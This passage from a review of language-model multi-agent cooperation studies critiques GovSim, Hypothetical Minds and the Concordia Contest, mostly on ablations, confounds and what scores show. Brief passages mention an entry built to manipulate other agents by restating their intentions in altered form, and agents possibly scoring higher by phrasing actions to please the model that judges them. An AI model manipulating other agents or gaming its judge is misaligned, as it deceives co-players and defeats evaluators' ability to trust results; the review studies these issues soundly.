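An early collapse also limits what anyone can conclude about the scaffold. At the first harvest, an agent's memory holds only one record, the size of the stock, and nobody has spoken yet. A group that empties the lake at that point has not used discussion or memories from earlier months, so for most of the models, GovSim measured little more than the answer to a single prompt.

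The story in that prompt mattered as well. The three versions have the same arithmetic, yet GPT-4-turbo survived every run at the lake and none on the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because it involves only fish, while the pasture involves both grass and sheep. However, Claude 3 Opus did at least as well on the pasture as at the lake, though five runs are too few to conclude much from this. The team also set the models to always choose the most likely word, which makes repeated runs similar, so five runs provide less information than usual.

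Survival doesn't imply good management, either. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo agents both survived every run at the lake, but GPT-4o agents did so partly by fishing too little. They caught 71 tons each over the year, compared with 109 for GPT-4-turbo agents.

### Adding one sentence

Universalization is the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. To encourage this reasoning, Piatti and colleagues added a line to each agent's memory. In the fishery, the line was a warning that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The simulation calculated F, the sustainable catch per agent, from the current stock.

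The line raised average survival time by 4 months and the average catch by 29 tons per agent. These averages leave out Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to run again, and two combinations of model and version that already survived every run. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Base model | Runs survived without the line, of 15 | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 8 |
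| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 15 |

(The paper labels the GPT-4-turbo results with the line "GPT-4", but the baseline it compares them with is GPT-4-turbo's.)

With the line, Llama-3-70B survived more often than GPT-4o did without it. The line did not help Llama-2-13B, which apparently could not use it, and GPT-4o could gain at most 7 runs. The benefit was largest for models of intermediate capability, so the interaction effect does not steadily increase or decrease as models improve.

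Adding one line to the agent's memory increased the number of surviving runs from 3 to 15. Extra computation can't explain the improvement, since the line requires no additional model calls. If a builder had packaged the same idea as a "moral reasoning module" that calculates the sustainable catch each month and has the base model reflect on it, the same improvement would have seemed to come from the module. The builder would therefore need a prompt-only control.

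The line suggests a way of thinking, but it also contains the answer to the arithmetic problem, which code computes from the stock, the growth rate and the number of agents. Piatti and colleagues tested no version that mentioned everyone acting alike but left out the number, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the moral principle from that of the calculation.

They attribute most collapses to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of greed. To test this, they gave each model sets of 150 short problems outside the simulation. Success at choosing a sustainable catch explained, by itself, 92% of the variation in survival time between models. But that test uses almost the same question as the monthly harvest, so a close match is unsurprising.

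The results for Llama-3-70B suggest that inability is only part of the explanation. The model calculated the sustainable limit correctly every time when the problem stated that all the fishermen would catch the same amount, and 76% of the time without that statement. Yet when asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in just 4% of cases. It rarely acted on the limit until the line gave it the number. On the pasture, however, Llama-3-70B groups used up the grass in the first month of every run, with or without the line.

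### Removing the discussion

In the other intervention, an ablation, Piatti and colleagues removed communication for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B). They report that over-usage rose by 22%, but their tables show that this means percentage points. Averaged over the four models and three versions, over-usage nearly doubled, from about 24% of harvests to 45%.

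The effect on survival is much less clear. Without discussion, average survival time fell from 6.8 months to 5.9, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Of the twelve combinations of model and version, five survived for less time without discussion, five survived for longer, and two lasted the full year either way. Claude 3 Opus's survival time fell from 10.2 months to 2.3 on the pasture but rose from 1.0 to 3.8 at the river. At the lake, GPT-4o's over-usage rose from almost nothing to 32%, yet every group survived, presumably because smaller catches made up for the large ones. The data support Piatti and colleagues' claim that communication is critical for cooperation when cooperation means restraint in individual harvests, but not when it means keeping the resource from collapsing.

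The ablation also removes more than conversation. Without a chat, the agents have no agreements to write into memory or reflect on later, and they make fewer model calls. In GovSim, the mayor announces what each agent caught at the start of the chat, so an experimenter who removes the chat has to decide whether the agents still get this information. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim without discussion, still provides it by listing everyone's earlier harvests in each agent's prompt.

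Piatti and colleagues removed only communication from the architecture. They did not ablate memory or reflection, so we can't tell from their results whether either module helped the successful groups survive. Memory may well have helped, because agents could use a stored note about a 10-ton limit to maintain an agreement from one month to the next. Testing this would require deleting the notes while keeping the discussion.

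Another experiment tested whether a group would maintain its restraint after a greedy newcomer joined. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined them, prompted to want only to make money and not to care whether the fish ran out. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the newcomer took a large first harvest, then cut back after the others objected. But the original four also had new prompts, which described them as caring about their village and its people. That description, as well as the norm they had established, may have helped them cope with the newcomer.

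### Does the sentence still help newer models?

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with and without the universalization line, running each setting three times. They included several models the original study had not tested. The table gives average survival times in months, first without the line and then with it.

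| Base model | Piatti and colleagues | Curvo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 6.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | 1.0 → 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 12.0 → 12.0 |

The line does not improve survival for models that already survive without it. Whether a model needs the line depends more on its ability than its age. GPT-4-turbo survived without it, while GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, needed it. The line can still increase the catch of a model that already survives. GPT-4o gained no survival time, but its catch rose from 71 to 116 tons per agent because the line showed how much it could safely take. DeepSeek-V3 already caught 119 of a possible 120 tons, so the line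 could barely improve its survival or its catch.

Curvo and colleagues also found that changing the story helped many of the same models survive without any hint about the sustainable limit. In the new story, housemates must take out rubbish before it builds up and makes the house unliveable. Curvo and colleagues describe this task as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Eight of eleven base models survived every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. GPT-4o-mini lasted twelve months instead of one. Curvo and colleagues relate this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation is that a model inclined to name large numbers will overfish a lake but keep a house clean. Either way, a module tested only in the fishery might get credit for correcting a problem that a different story would have avoided.

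The other agents' base models affect the result too. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo both had perfect survival among copies of themselves. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group still survived the full year. With four GPT-4-turbo agents, it lasted 3.7 months on average. Groups with a majority of GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed within the first two months, usually before any discussion could help. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim to study relationships between agents, gives every agent in a team the same base model. This makes the effect of an intervention easier to isolate, but it leaves out mixed groups, where two models that do equally well among their own copies can perform very differently.

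Two more replications are relevant to why the line works. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), models trained for step-by-step reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1, did better than general-purpose models of similar size. The paper also compared prompts that stated the limit explicitly with more abstract ones. Older models benefited considerably from explicit limits, while newer models coped better when the limits were only implied.

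Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, went further in separating the effect of the number from that of the principle. They confirmed that the line improves performance but concluded that most of the improvement comes from its numerical guidance. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. They also found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output could manage the resource sustainably, which no model of that size had done in the original study. Both findings weaken the case for crediting moral reasoning, because the line worked mainly by supplying a calculation that newer models can increasingly do and act on without help.

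The models named in these replications date from early 2025 or before, so we don't know how much the line would help a current frontier model. Comparing scores across papers won't answer this, because the agents' prompts differ between versions of GovSim. Piatti and colleagues added the line only for one experiment, while *Theory of Scene* treats it as a standard part of GovSim and removes it. A GovSim score is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the agents had the line.

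## Hypothetical Minds: removing parts of an agent tested against unfamiliar partners

Piatti and colleagues never removed the memory or reflection modules from their fishermen. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) removed parts of their agent one at a time and tested it against partners that behaved quite differently from it. The agent, also called Hypothetical Minds, writes down hypotheses about a partner's strategy and keeps the ones that predict what the partner does next.

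### The Melting Pot games

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent games for testing how agents cope with partners they have not met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. The first version had over 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that the agents already know the substrate (the game environment), so that the test measures how they handle unfamiliar partners rather than whether they understand the rules.

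Cross and colleagues used four substrates with 30 scenarios in total:

- **Running With Scissors, two players (9 scenarios).** The players walk around a map and collect yellow, purple or blue boxes, which stand for rock, paper and scissors. Either can start a duel, and the boxes they carry decide who gains and who loses.
- **Running With Scissors, arena (8).** One agent plays the same game among seven co-players.
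- **Prisoner's Dilemma (10).** Boxes stand for cooperating or defecting. Each player gets about 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A defector gets 5 from a cooperator, who gets nothing.
- **Collaborative Cooking (3).** Two cooks on opposite sides of a divided kitchen make tomato soup with a partner who is skilled, half-trained or completely inactive.

The co-players are simple programs or small trained networks. One always plays rock. Another plays whatever would have beaten the agent's previous choice, so if the agent just played rock, this co-player plays paper next and the agent should play scissors.

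### How the agent forms a hypothesis

Perception is mostly ordinary code. It cuts the game image into squares, labels each square by comparing it with hand-labelled examples, and gives the base model a list of objects and coordinates. Memory consists of two lists, one of where the agent last saw each object and one of its earlier duels and rewards. A subgoal module has the base model break a plan into a few commands, such as moving to a certain box, and a path-finding algorithm carries them out.

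The theory-of-mind module, named after the human ability to infer what others believe and intend, supplies the plan. After each duel it goes through four steps:

1. The base model estimates what the opponent was carrying. The agent never sees this and has to work it out from its own boxes and its reward.
2. The module compares this estimate with the predictions that up to five of its best hypotheses made before the duel, and updates their scores.
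3. If no hypothesis has a high enough score, the base model writes a new one. It sees the history of duels and the best earlier hypotheses, which it can improve or repeat. Cross and colleagues call this refinement.
4. The base model predicts the opponent's next choice and picks a counter to it.

A hypothesis starts with a value V of 0. After each prediction the module applies the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

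where r is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and α, the learning rate, is 0.3. Suppose the hypothesis is that the opponent always plays rock. After one correct prediction its value is 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. Further correct predictions raise it to 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. The module treats a hypothesis as validated above 0.7, so this one qualifies after four correct predictions. It then guides the agent's play, and the module stops generating alternatives.

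If the opponent now plays paper, the value drops to 0.76 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.76) = 0.23. A single wrong prediction always makes a hypothesis lose its validated status, since even a maximum value of 1 would fall to 0.4. The agent then acts on its newest hypothesis, which may not be its best. Refinement reduces this problem, because the base model is prompted to repeat an earlier hypothesis that already fits well.

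As in Sarkar and colleagues' norm module, the base model affects the inputs to the arithmetic but not the arithmetic itself. If the base model misjudges the opponent's boxes, the agent will reward the wrong hypotheses. In the kitchen, code records what the partner did, but the agent makes another model call to check whether the prediction matched it.

### Results by type of game

Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three other language-model agents built from the same parts. ReAct has only the subgoal module and reasons in words before acting. Reflexion also evaluates its own finished plans. PlanReAct makes a high-level plan first, as Hypothetical Minds does, but does not generate or score hypotheses. The team also included two reinforcement-learning agents, PPO and OPRE. They trained PPO for 100 million steps, using starter code from the 2023 Melting Pot Contest, and took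 the scores for OPRE from the Melting Pot 2.0 paper. The table gives the average reward across each game's scenarios, calculated from the scores for single scenarios.

| Game | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors, two players | 44.9 | 12.8 | 16.7 | 8.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Scissors, arena | 14.3 | −2.2 | 2.7 | −1.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cooking | 518 | 384 | 365 | 288 | 110 | 40 |
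| Prisoner's Dilemma | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

The advantage is largest in the competitive games. With two players, Hypothetical Minds had the highest average in all nine scenarios, but its lead over PlanReAct against the opponent that counters the last move (23.2 to 21.1) was well within the random variation of five episodes each. In the arena, it led in six of eight scenarios.

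PlanReAct is the most useful comparison, because Cross and colleagues describe the theory-of-mind module as the only difference between it and their agent. That is true in the scissors games, but in the kitchen they also gave Hypothetical Minds the self-reflection step from Reflexion, to stop it repeating actions that had no effect. Its 134-point lead over PlanReAct in the kitchen is therefore the combined effect of both additions, and no agent in the comparison had a high-level plan with only one of them.

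In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the module made little difference overall. Hypothetical Minds averaged 1.6 points more than ReAct, with a standard error of about 2. An earlier version of the paper, which did not include OPRE, reported that Hypothetical Minds had the highest reward in this game. The current version includes OPRE, a trained agent, which has the highest average and the best score in eight of ten scenarios. The OPRE figures come from another team's runs, so small differences mean little, but OPRE's lead over Hypothetical Minds is not small.

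The module also costs more to run. A two-player episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10 with Hypothetical Minds, $8 with Reflexion, $6 with ReAct and $4 with PlanReAct. None of these baselines was matched to Hypothetical Minds on the number of model calls. But Reflexion cost twice as much as PlanReAct and scored only slightly higher, and ReAct cost more than PlanReAct and scored lower, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain a lead of about 30 points.

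### Removing evaluation and refinement

The detailed ablation covers only the two-player scissors game. Cross and colleagues compared five versions of the module:

| Version | Asks about the opponent's strategy | Scores hypotheses | Refines hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for all the steps | yes | no | no |
| A separate call for each step | yes | no | no |
| Separate calls with scoring | yes | yes | no |
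| Full module | yes | yes | yes |
| Scoring and refinement only | no | yes | yes |

Splitting the single call into separate steps raised the reward in most scenarios. Both versions that scored hypotheses about the opponent earned at least 10 points in every scenario. Without scoring, GPT-4 was inconsistent at finding the right hypothesis from the history of duels. Scoring is therefore the best-supported part of the module. The evidence for refinement is weaker because the version without it also did well in every scenario. Cross and colleagues highlight the full module's result against the opponent that counters the last move.

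The last version prompts GPT-4 for a good strategy for the agent, rather than for an account of what the opponent is doing, and scores that strategy by the rewards it brings or would have brought. It did very well against adaptive opponents and poorly against fixed ones. Cross and colleagues conclude that without an explicit model of the opponent, GPT-4 acts as if it is facing an adaptive player like itself.

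The prompt that asks the base model for a hypothesis also contains hints about the opponent, which could be a simpler explanation for the gain. It states that opponents "are not necessarily a smart agent that adapts to your strategy", and suggests that the opponent may make the same choice every time and that a run of high rewards for one choice is a sign of this. Removing the questions about the opponent probably removed these hints too. Adding the hints to PlanReAct or to the last version, as a prompt-only control, would show how much of the gain they explain.

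Cross and colleagues also show that reward rises sharply around the time a hypothesis is validated and stays high afterwards. Part of this rise follows from the scoring rule, because a hypothesis reaches the threshold only after several correct predictions, and a player who predicts correctly in rock, paper, scissors will usually win.

### Three base models, one of them with a comparison

The team also ran the complete agent on GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, three times per model. GPT-4 did by far the best in every game. Llama 3 came second in two-player scissors and in the kitchen, but scored slightly below GPT-3.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It could not play in the arena because the prompts were too long for it. The settings also differed, as GPT-4's limit on reply length was twice that of the other models.

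These runs show that the full agent depends heavily on its base model. They don't show whether the module helps or hurts a weaker model such as GPT-3.5, because the agents without the module ran only on GPT-4.

In a follow-up study, *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), a simplified version of the agent played plain rock, paper, scissors, with no map. It played 300 rounds against each of seven programs, which each followed a pattern in 90% of rounds. With GPT-4o as the base model, the agent won 74–77% of rounds against three of the four simplest patterns, where a random player wins a third. Without the theory-of-mind module, it won between 14% and 50% against the simple patterns. Removing only the scoring of hypotheses and the display of earlier good ones also lowered performance considerably.

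The fourth simple program copied the agent's previous move. GPT-4o kept misreading this as an attempt to beat that move, and the full agent won less often than a random player would. GPT-4o did better than chance when it chose its moves directly, without the module or any written reasoning. With Llama 3, the full agent beat the copying program easily. A builder who tested only this opponent would conclude that the scaffold harms GPT-4o and might suit Llama 3, although nobody ran Llama 3 without the scaffold.

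The follow-up also found that the agent's weak point was coming up with the right hypothesis. When the experimenters gave it a correct description of its opponent's strategy, it won over 80% of rounds against six of the seven programs. Sampling more hypotheses from GPT-4o did not have this effect, but the agent improved when the experimenters steered it towards kinds of hypotheses it had not been considering. Scoring can only select from the hypotheses the base model proposes, so it should help most with a model that finds the right one some of the time. A weaker model may never propose it, and a stronger one may settle on it at once, which would make scoring unnecessary. Neither experiment tested this.

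### Similar steps with a newer model

Neither paper tested a model newer than GPT-4o. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested related steps on newer models, including GPT-5.4, though they did not use Hypothetical Minds. Their models played 50-round matches of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins a point by making the same choice as the opponent and the hider wins one by making the other choice. In one condition, the model had to write down the opponent's likely strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing, much like the theory-of-mind module without the scores.

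Against an opponent that models how others learn, this raised GPT-5.4's result by 9.0 points per match as hider (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). As seeker it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. Qwen3.6-35B showed no clear change in either role against the same opponent. Qwen2.5-32B lost 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a simpler opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. The size of these losses is unreliable because the runs with the open models also differed in prompts and software, and one hider instruction was ambiguous. Still, the results give no reason to think such prompts help only weak models.

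GPT-5.4 had the same weakness as GPT-4o. In a test with fixed histories, Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent believed, and the share of its decisions that matched the best available choice rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. This result comes from 54 decisions in six matches. The model's forecasts did not reliably improve when it had to write its own account of the opponent's beliefs or keep its own memory notes.

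### Unfamiliar to the agent, familiar to its designers

The partners are unfamiliar to Hypothetical Minds in the sense that its prompts don't identify them and it has to discover each one's strategy during the episode. But Cross and colleagues did not hold out any scenarios for testing. They tested the agent on Melting Pot's published scenarios, which describe every co-player and often include advice on how to beat it.

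The prompts contain signs of this knowledge. In the scissors games, they include a statement that opponents almost always collect only one kind of box before a duel, and advice to collect four to six boxes before starting a duel. The other language-model agents also received this general guidance, so it does not explain the module's lead over them. It makes the comparison with PPO less even, though, because PPO had to learn everything by playing against other agents in training. The hints about fixed and adaptive opponents are more concerning because they closely match the actual list of scissors opponents. Testing against new opponents written by someone who had not seen the prompts would show whether the module's advantage depends on these hints.

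### Reading a strategy and following a norm

No group in these games enforces rules about how the agent should behave. Reward measures how well the agent exploits or accommodates its partners, and maximising it sometimes conflicts with cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent scores highest against a partner who always cooperates by defecting every time. A better theory-of-mind module could therefore lower cooperation by helping a reward-maximising agent recognise and exploit such partners.

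The scenarios closest to norm-following are those where the partner punishes defection but forgives. Four partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma do this, two of them only after the agent has punished them first. Hypothetical Minds averaged 46.7 points with these four, compared with 42.7 for OPRE and 40.4 for PlanReAct. Cross and colleagues report that it cooperated with them more consistently and avoided cycles of revenge. This suggests that the module can help an agent learn how a partner responds to its behaviour, which is also part of learning a norm.

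But a hypothesis scores well for any correct prediction about behaviour, so one about a habit that nobody enforces would reach the threshold as easily as one about a norm. An agent that acted on both would over-imitate. To learn the norm, the module would have to predict when the others will object and score its hypotheses on those predictions. Wynn and colleagues' norm modules include one based on theory of mind.

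Experimenting can also hurt an agent's results. One Prisoner's Dilemma partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for the rest of the episode. All the language-model agents did poorly with this partner, because they could only find out whether it would tolerate a defection by defecting.

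## The Concordia Contest: one fixed model and 25 competing architectures

Cross and colleagues wrote both their own agent and the language-model agents they compared it with. In the Concordia Contest, 25 teams each wrote a scaffold, and the organisers ran all of them on the same base model. One of the organisers' aims, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 post *Concordia Contest*, was to report on "what agent designs result in higher cooperation". But the contest ranked complete agents that differed in many ways at once, so the ranking on its own doesn't show which design features led to higher cooperation.

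### How a Concordia simulation works

Concordia is an open-source library for simulating agents that act and talk in plain English. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, modelled it on tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In those games, players say what their characters try to do, and a game master decides what happens. Concordia's game master is a program that calls a language model to make these decisions.

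Suppose a merchant tries to buy ten apples for 20 coins. The game master checks whether she has the money, decides whether the sale goes through, records the event in a sentence and updates everyone's coins. It then sends each agent a description of what that agent would have noticed.

The agents have two kinds of memory. Long-term memory is a growing list of observations, and it uses the same retrieval method as Park and colleagues' memory stream. Working memory is much shorter and consists of the current states of the agent's components. A component is a module that tracks one aspect of the agent's situation, such as its plan or its finances, and its state is a statement such as "Alice is at work". If m_t is the long-term memory at step t, z_t the working memory and p the base model, component i updates its state z^i by

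z^i_{t+1} ~ p(· | f^i(z_t, m_t))

and the agent chooses its action a_t by

a_t ~ p(· | f^a(z_t))

The sign ~ means that the program samples the left-hand side from the base model's possible replies. The function f^i builds the prompt for the component, and f^a builds the prompt for the action, in the simplest case by joining the components' states. Long-term memory does not appear in the second line, so a past event can influence the action only if a component brings it into working memory.

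The base model appears in both lines. A weak model can therefore harm the agent in two ways, by misjudging a partner or by failing to act on a correct judgement. Some components avoid the first problem because they are ordinary code. A hunger component, for example, can count the calories the agent has eaten.

The later paper *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Concordia in which one acting component makes the decision and any number of context components supply it with information. The paper points out that a researcher can replace a single component to find out, for instance, why an agent fails at negotiation. This makes Concordia well suited to ablations, but the contest compared whole agents.

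### Five substrates and one score

Each team submitted a single agent for all the scenarios, as the organisers had required in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, their call for entries. There were five substrates:

- In Haggling, two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds. A deal benefits both sides, but each wants the better price.
- In Pub Coordination, friends choose where to spend the evening. They want to be together but have different favourite pubs, and a pub may be closed without warning.
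- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but anyone who keeps working earns that day's pay.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk to each other and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance, which they also have to sell to influential people at home.

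The organisers gave every character its own life history, memories and personality, which the entrants could not see when they designed their agents.

Smith and colleagues define the score as a rate of cooperation in their general protocol, but in the contest itself they ranked agents by their average returns. A language model assigned these returns based on the events the game master generated. The organisers designed the substrates so that an agent would usually have to cooperate to earn a high return, so they treat the return as a measure of cooperation. However, some of the final scenarios also had uncooperative co-players and chances to exploit others, so a high return does not always mean that an agent cooperated. The return does not measure norm adherence either, since nobody counted how often an agent followed a rule.

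### One base model for every entry

All agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model that Google released in 2024. Smith and colleagues chose it over models from the Llama and Mistral families because it performed best for its cost. They limited how many calls an agent could make at each step and how long its prompts and replies could be, and they banned outside tools and databases during the evaluation.

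Fixing the model prevented a team with more money from winning with an ordinary scaffold on a better model. It also ruled out differences in model ability as an explanation for why one entry outscored another. But a contest on one model cannot show whether architecture and model interact, so the better entry might not keep its advantage on another model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have results for only one model and say they could not afford the computation for more.

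The advantages would probably change with a different model. The teams spent two months adjusting their agents to the contest's scoring system and made 878 submission attempts in total. Some also compared different versions of Gemma on their own machines. The prompts they kept suit the model they were tuned on, and another model may respond best to different ones.

Some scaffolds may also do work that a stronger model would do unaided. One entry, code_agent, evaluates each possible action with a utility function written in Python. This could help a small model that calculates badly much more than a model that calculates well. Similarly, Piatti and colleagues' universalization line stopped affecting survival once models could manage the lake without it. Other scaffolds could be more useful with a stronger model, especially those with long instructions that a small model can't follow.

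The entry peace_agent illustrates how the co-players' model can matter too. Its designers tried to manipulate other agents by repeating those agents' stated intentions in a slightly altered form, which they hoped would exploit weaknesses in how language models learn from a conversation. Any success would depend on how easily the co-players are confused. The published Elo table has no agent under this name, so the entry's result is unclear.

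According to Smith and colleagues, reproducing the results requires no special computing resources beyond access to Gemma 2 9B. This implies that the game master, the scoring model and the organisers' co-players used the same model as the entries. If so, a scaffold could score higher either because it makes better decisions or because it phrases its actions in a way that Gemma interprets favourably when judging them.

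The call limit caps computation but does not equalise it. The rules allow one agent to make a single call per step and another to use its full allowance, so comparing them does not control for the number of calls. The rules also did not equalise development resources. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey after the contest, 14 felt held back by a lack of computing power, which affected how much they could test.

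### Five entries clearly beat the supplied agent

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Smith and colleagues rescaled every score so that 0 was the theoretical minimum in a scenario and 1 the theoretical maximum. The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, so it earned a little under half of the available range. This figure measures the agents' results in the scenarios, not how often they cooperated.

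The organisers also ran a ready-made agent, called the rational agent, as a baseline. Using a statistical model that accounted for differences in scenario difficulty, they found that only five entries did significantly better than this baseline. Most entries did about as well or significantly worse.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's post reports a higher count, with 15 of the 25 submissions beating the best baseline. This is compatible with the count of five, because 15 entries have a higher Elo rating than the rational agent, but for most of them the lead was small enough to be chance. With 25 entries and 95% intervals, chance alone would be expected to put fewer than one entry clearly above the baseline, so the five that were clearly above it are good evidence that a scaffold can improve results on Gemma 2 9B. But the baseline was itself a complete scaffold with memory, so the comparison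 does not show how much a scaffold adds to the bare model.

### The designers' descriptions and the ratings

Elo ratings come from chess and summarise how often each agent outscores the others. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with a lead of D points should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The table shows designers' descriptions of their agents and the agents' ratings in the evaluation phase. The last column, calculated from this formula, gives the share of comparisons each agent should win against the rational agent.

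| Entry | Designers' description | Elo | Expected wins against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | Picks one of several "expert" personalities to suit the opponents | 1588 | 65% |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Infers a model of the world and the other agents, then reasons as a trusted adviser | 1577 | 64% |
| super_agent | Theory of mind with a fixed risk-averse strategy | 1566 | 63% |
| taehun_cgcal | Looks for common ground while keeping its own profit in mind | 1564 | 62% |
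| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | Scores each action for expected loss and picks the lowest | 1562 | 62% |
| code_agent | Maximises a utility function written in Python, with added qualitative reasoning | 1539 | 59% |
| Synthetic_tom | Theory of mind: infers others' goals, beliefs and likely actions | 1523 | 57% |
| GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal | Reputation system, memory and negotiation techniques | 1497 | 53% |
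| rational agent | Supplied baseline | 1477 | 50% |
| Secret AIgent | Optimised personality traits and detection of its own clones | 1460 | 48% |
| suCCess | Component tree with perception, role-playing and reflection | 1442 | 45% |
| J7_se7en | Layers of questions about itself, its emotions, the group and risks | 1412 | 41% |

These gaps are modest. Even MegaMind should lose about a third of its comparisons with the baseline. Smith and colleagues warn that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents are close together, and they ranked the entries by four other methods as well. The baseline came between 14th and 17th of 26 under all five methods, and J7_se7en was always among the bottom three. Synthetic_tom ranged from 3rd to 10th. Under one method, which treats every run as a separate vote, suCCess tied with the baseline.

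The table does not establish that theory of mind helps or that reflection hurts, because no two entries differ only in whether they have one of these modules. GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal, for example, combines core beliefs, social understanding, memory, a reputation system, advice from the negotiator Chris Voss and the economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. Its 20-point lead over the baseline could come from any of these or from several together. One of them could even have lowered its score while the others raised it.

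The contest provides no evidence on whether having a memory helps, because every Concordia agent has one, including the agent that GEM's designers extended with their own additions to memory. Many entrants probably had some form of reflection too. The organisers' starter notebook is named after three questions that Concordia agents can use to choose an action, and one of them, "What kind of person am I?", is Concordia's standard prompt for self-reflection. So an entry may include reflection even if its designers don't mention it.

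The labels also cover very different programs. Two entries with "loss aversion" in their names have ratings of 1562 and 1476, and this 86-point gap is larger than the one between Synthetic_tom and suCCess. The names themselves may be misleading, since a few teams disguised their agents' names to stop rivals from copying them, which is another reason not to judge a module by its label.

Synthetic_tom's designers "attribute performance gains" to theory-of-mind reasoning, but the agent also infers the rules of the game, including the payoffs, from earlier interactions. Knowing the payoffs might improve its performance even if it never considered what its partners believed. To separate the two effects, the team would need to run the agent without the questions about other people, then without the questions about the rules, and then without either set but with the same number of calls.

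Designers' accounts are also unreliable evidence. The suCCess team writes that its experiments show improved cooperation and performance, but its agent finished 35 points below the baseline. The claim may be true of the comparison the team made during development. Most survey respondents had tested their ideas in small experiments or against baseline agents, and 12 of the 20 also mentioned intuition or educated guesses.

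The low ratings of suCCess and J7_se7en are consistent with Liu's finding that reflection can hurt a small model, but other explanations fit equally well. A long series of questions lengthens the prompt, gives a small model more chances to contradict itself and uses up calls that the agent could have spent on choosing its action. A bug could also explain the low ratings.

Other studies have made more controlled comparisons of similar components. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) starts from a base architecture that summarises observations and assesses the situation, then adds persona and theory-of-mind components to see which ones an agent needs to reproduce human behaviour. This design lets researchers trace a change in behaviour to the added components. *ID-RAG* (2025) tested a module that retrieves facts about an agent's identity in a Concordia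 election simulation, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B as base models. All the agents began with the same memories. The study measured how consistently agents stayed in character, not whether they cooperated, but the same approach would work for the contest's substrates.

### Differences between the teams

The teams differed in skill as well as in their ideas. In the survey, people who rated themselves as more experienced with open-source code tended to place higher. The correlation between this experience and final rank was −0.95, which is negative because first place is rank 1. The correlation was −0.81 for programming skill and only −0.10 for knowledge of machine learning. People who rated themselves highly at working with language models tended to finish lower (+0.48).

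A correlation of −0.95 is surprisingly strong for a self-assessment by at most 20 teams, and respondents may have known their placing when they rated themselves. Still, a link between programming skill and rank is plausible. Entrants complained about a steep learning curve, bugs in the tutorial, incomplete logs and difficulty reproducing the online test on their own machines. Experienced programmers could solve these problems sooner and spend more time improving their agents. A good module from a less experienced team might then lose to a mediocre one that worked as intended.

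Teams that had tried a different core idea before settling on their final one ranked 10.4 on average, compared with 22.0 for those that had not. Exploration may have helped, as Smith and colleagues suggest, but teams with more time or computing power may also have both explored more and built better agents. An ablation would largely remove these differences between teams, because the same people would build both versions of the agent.

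### Whether the agents carried out their strategies

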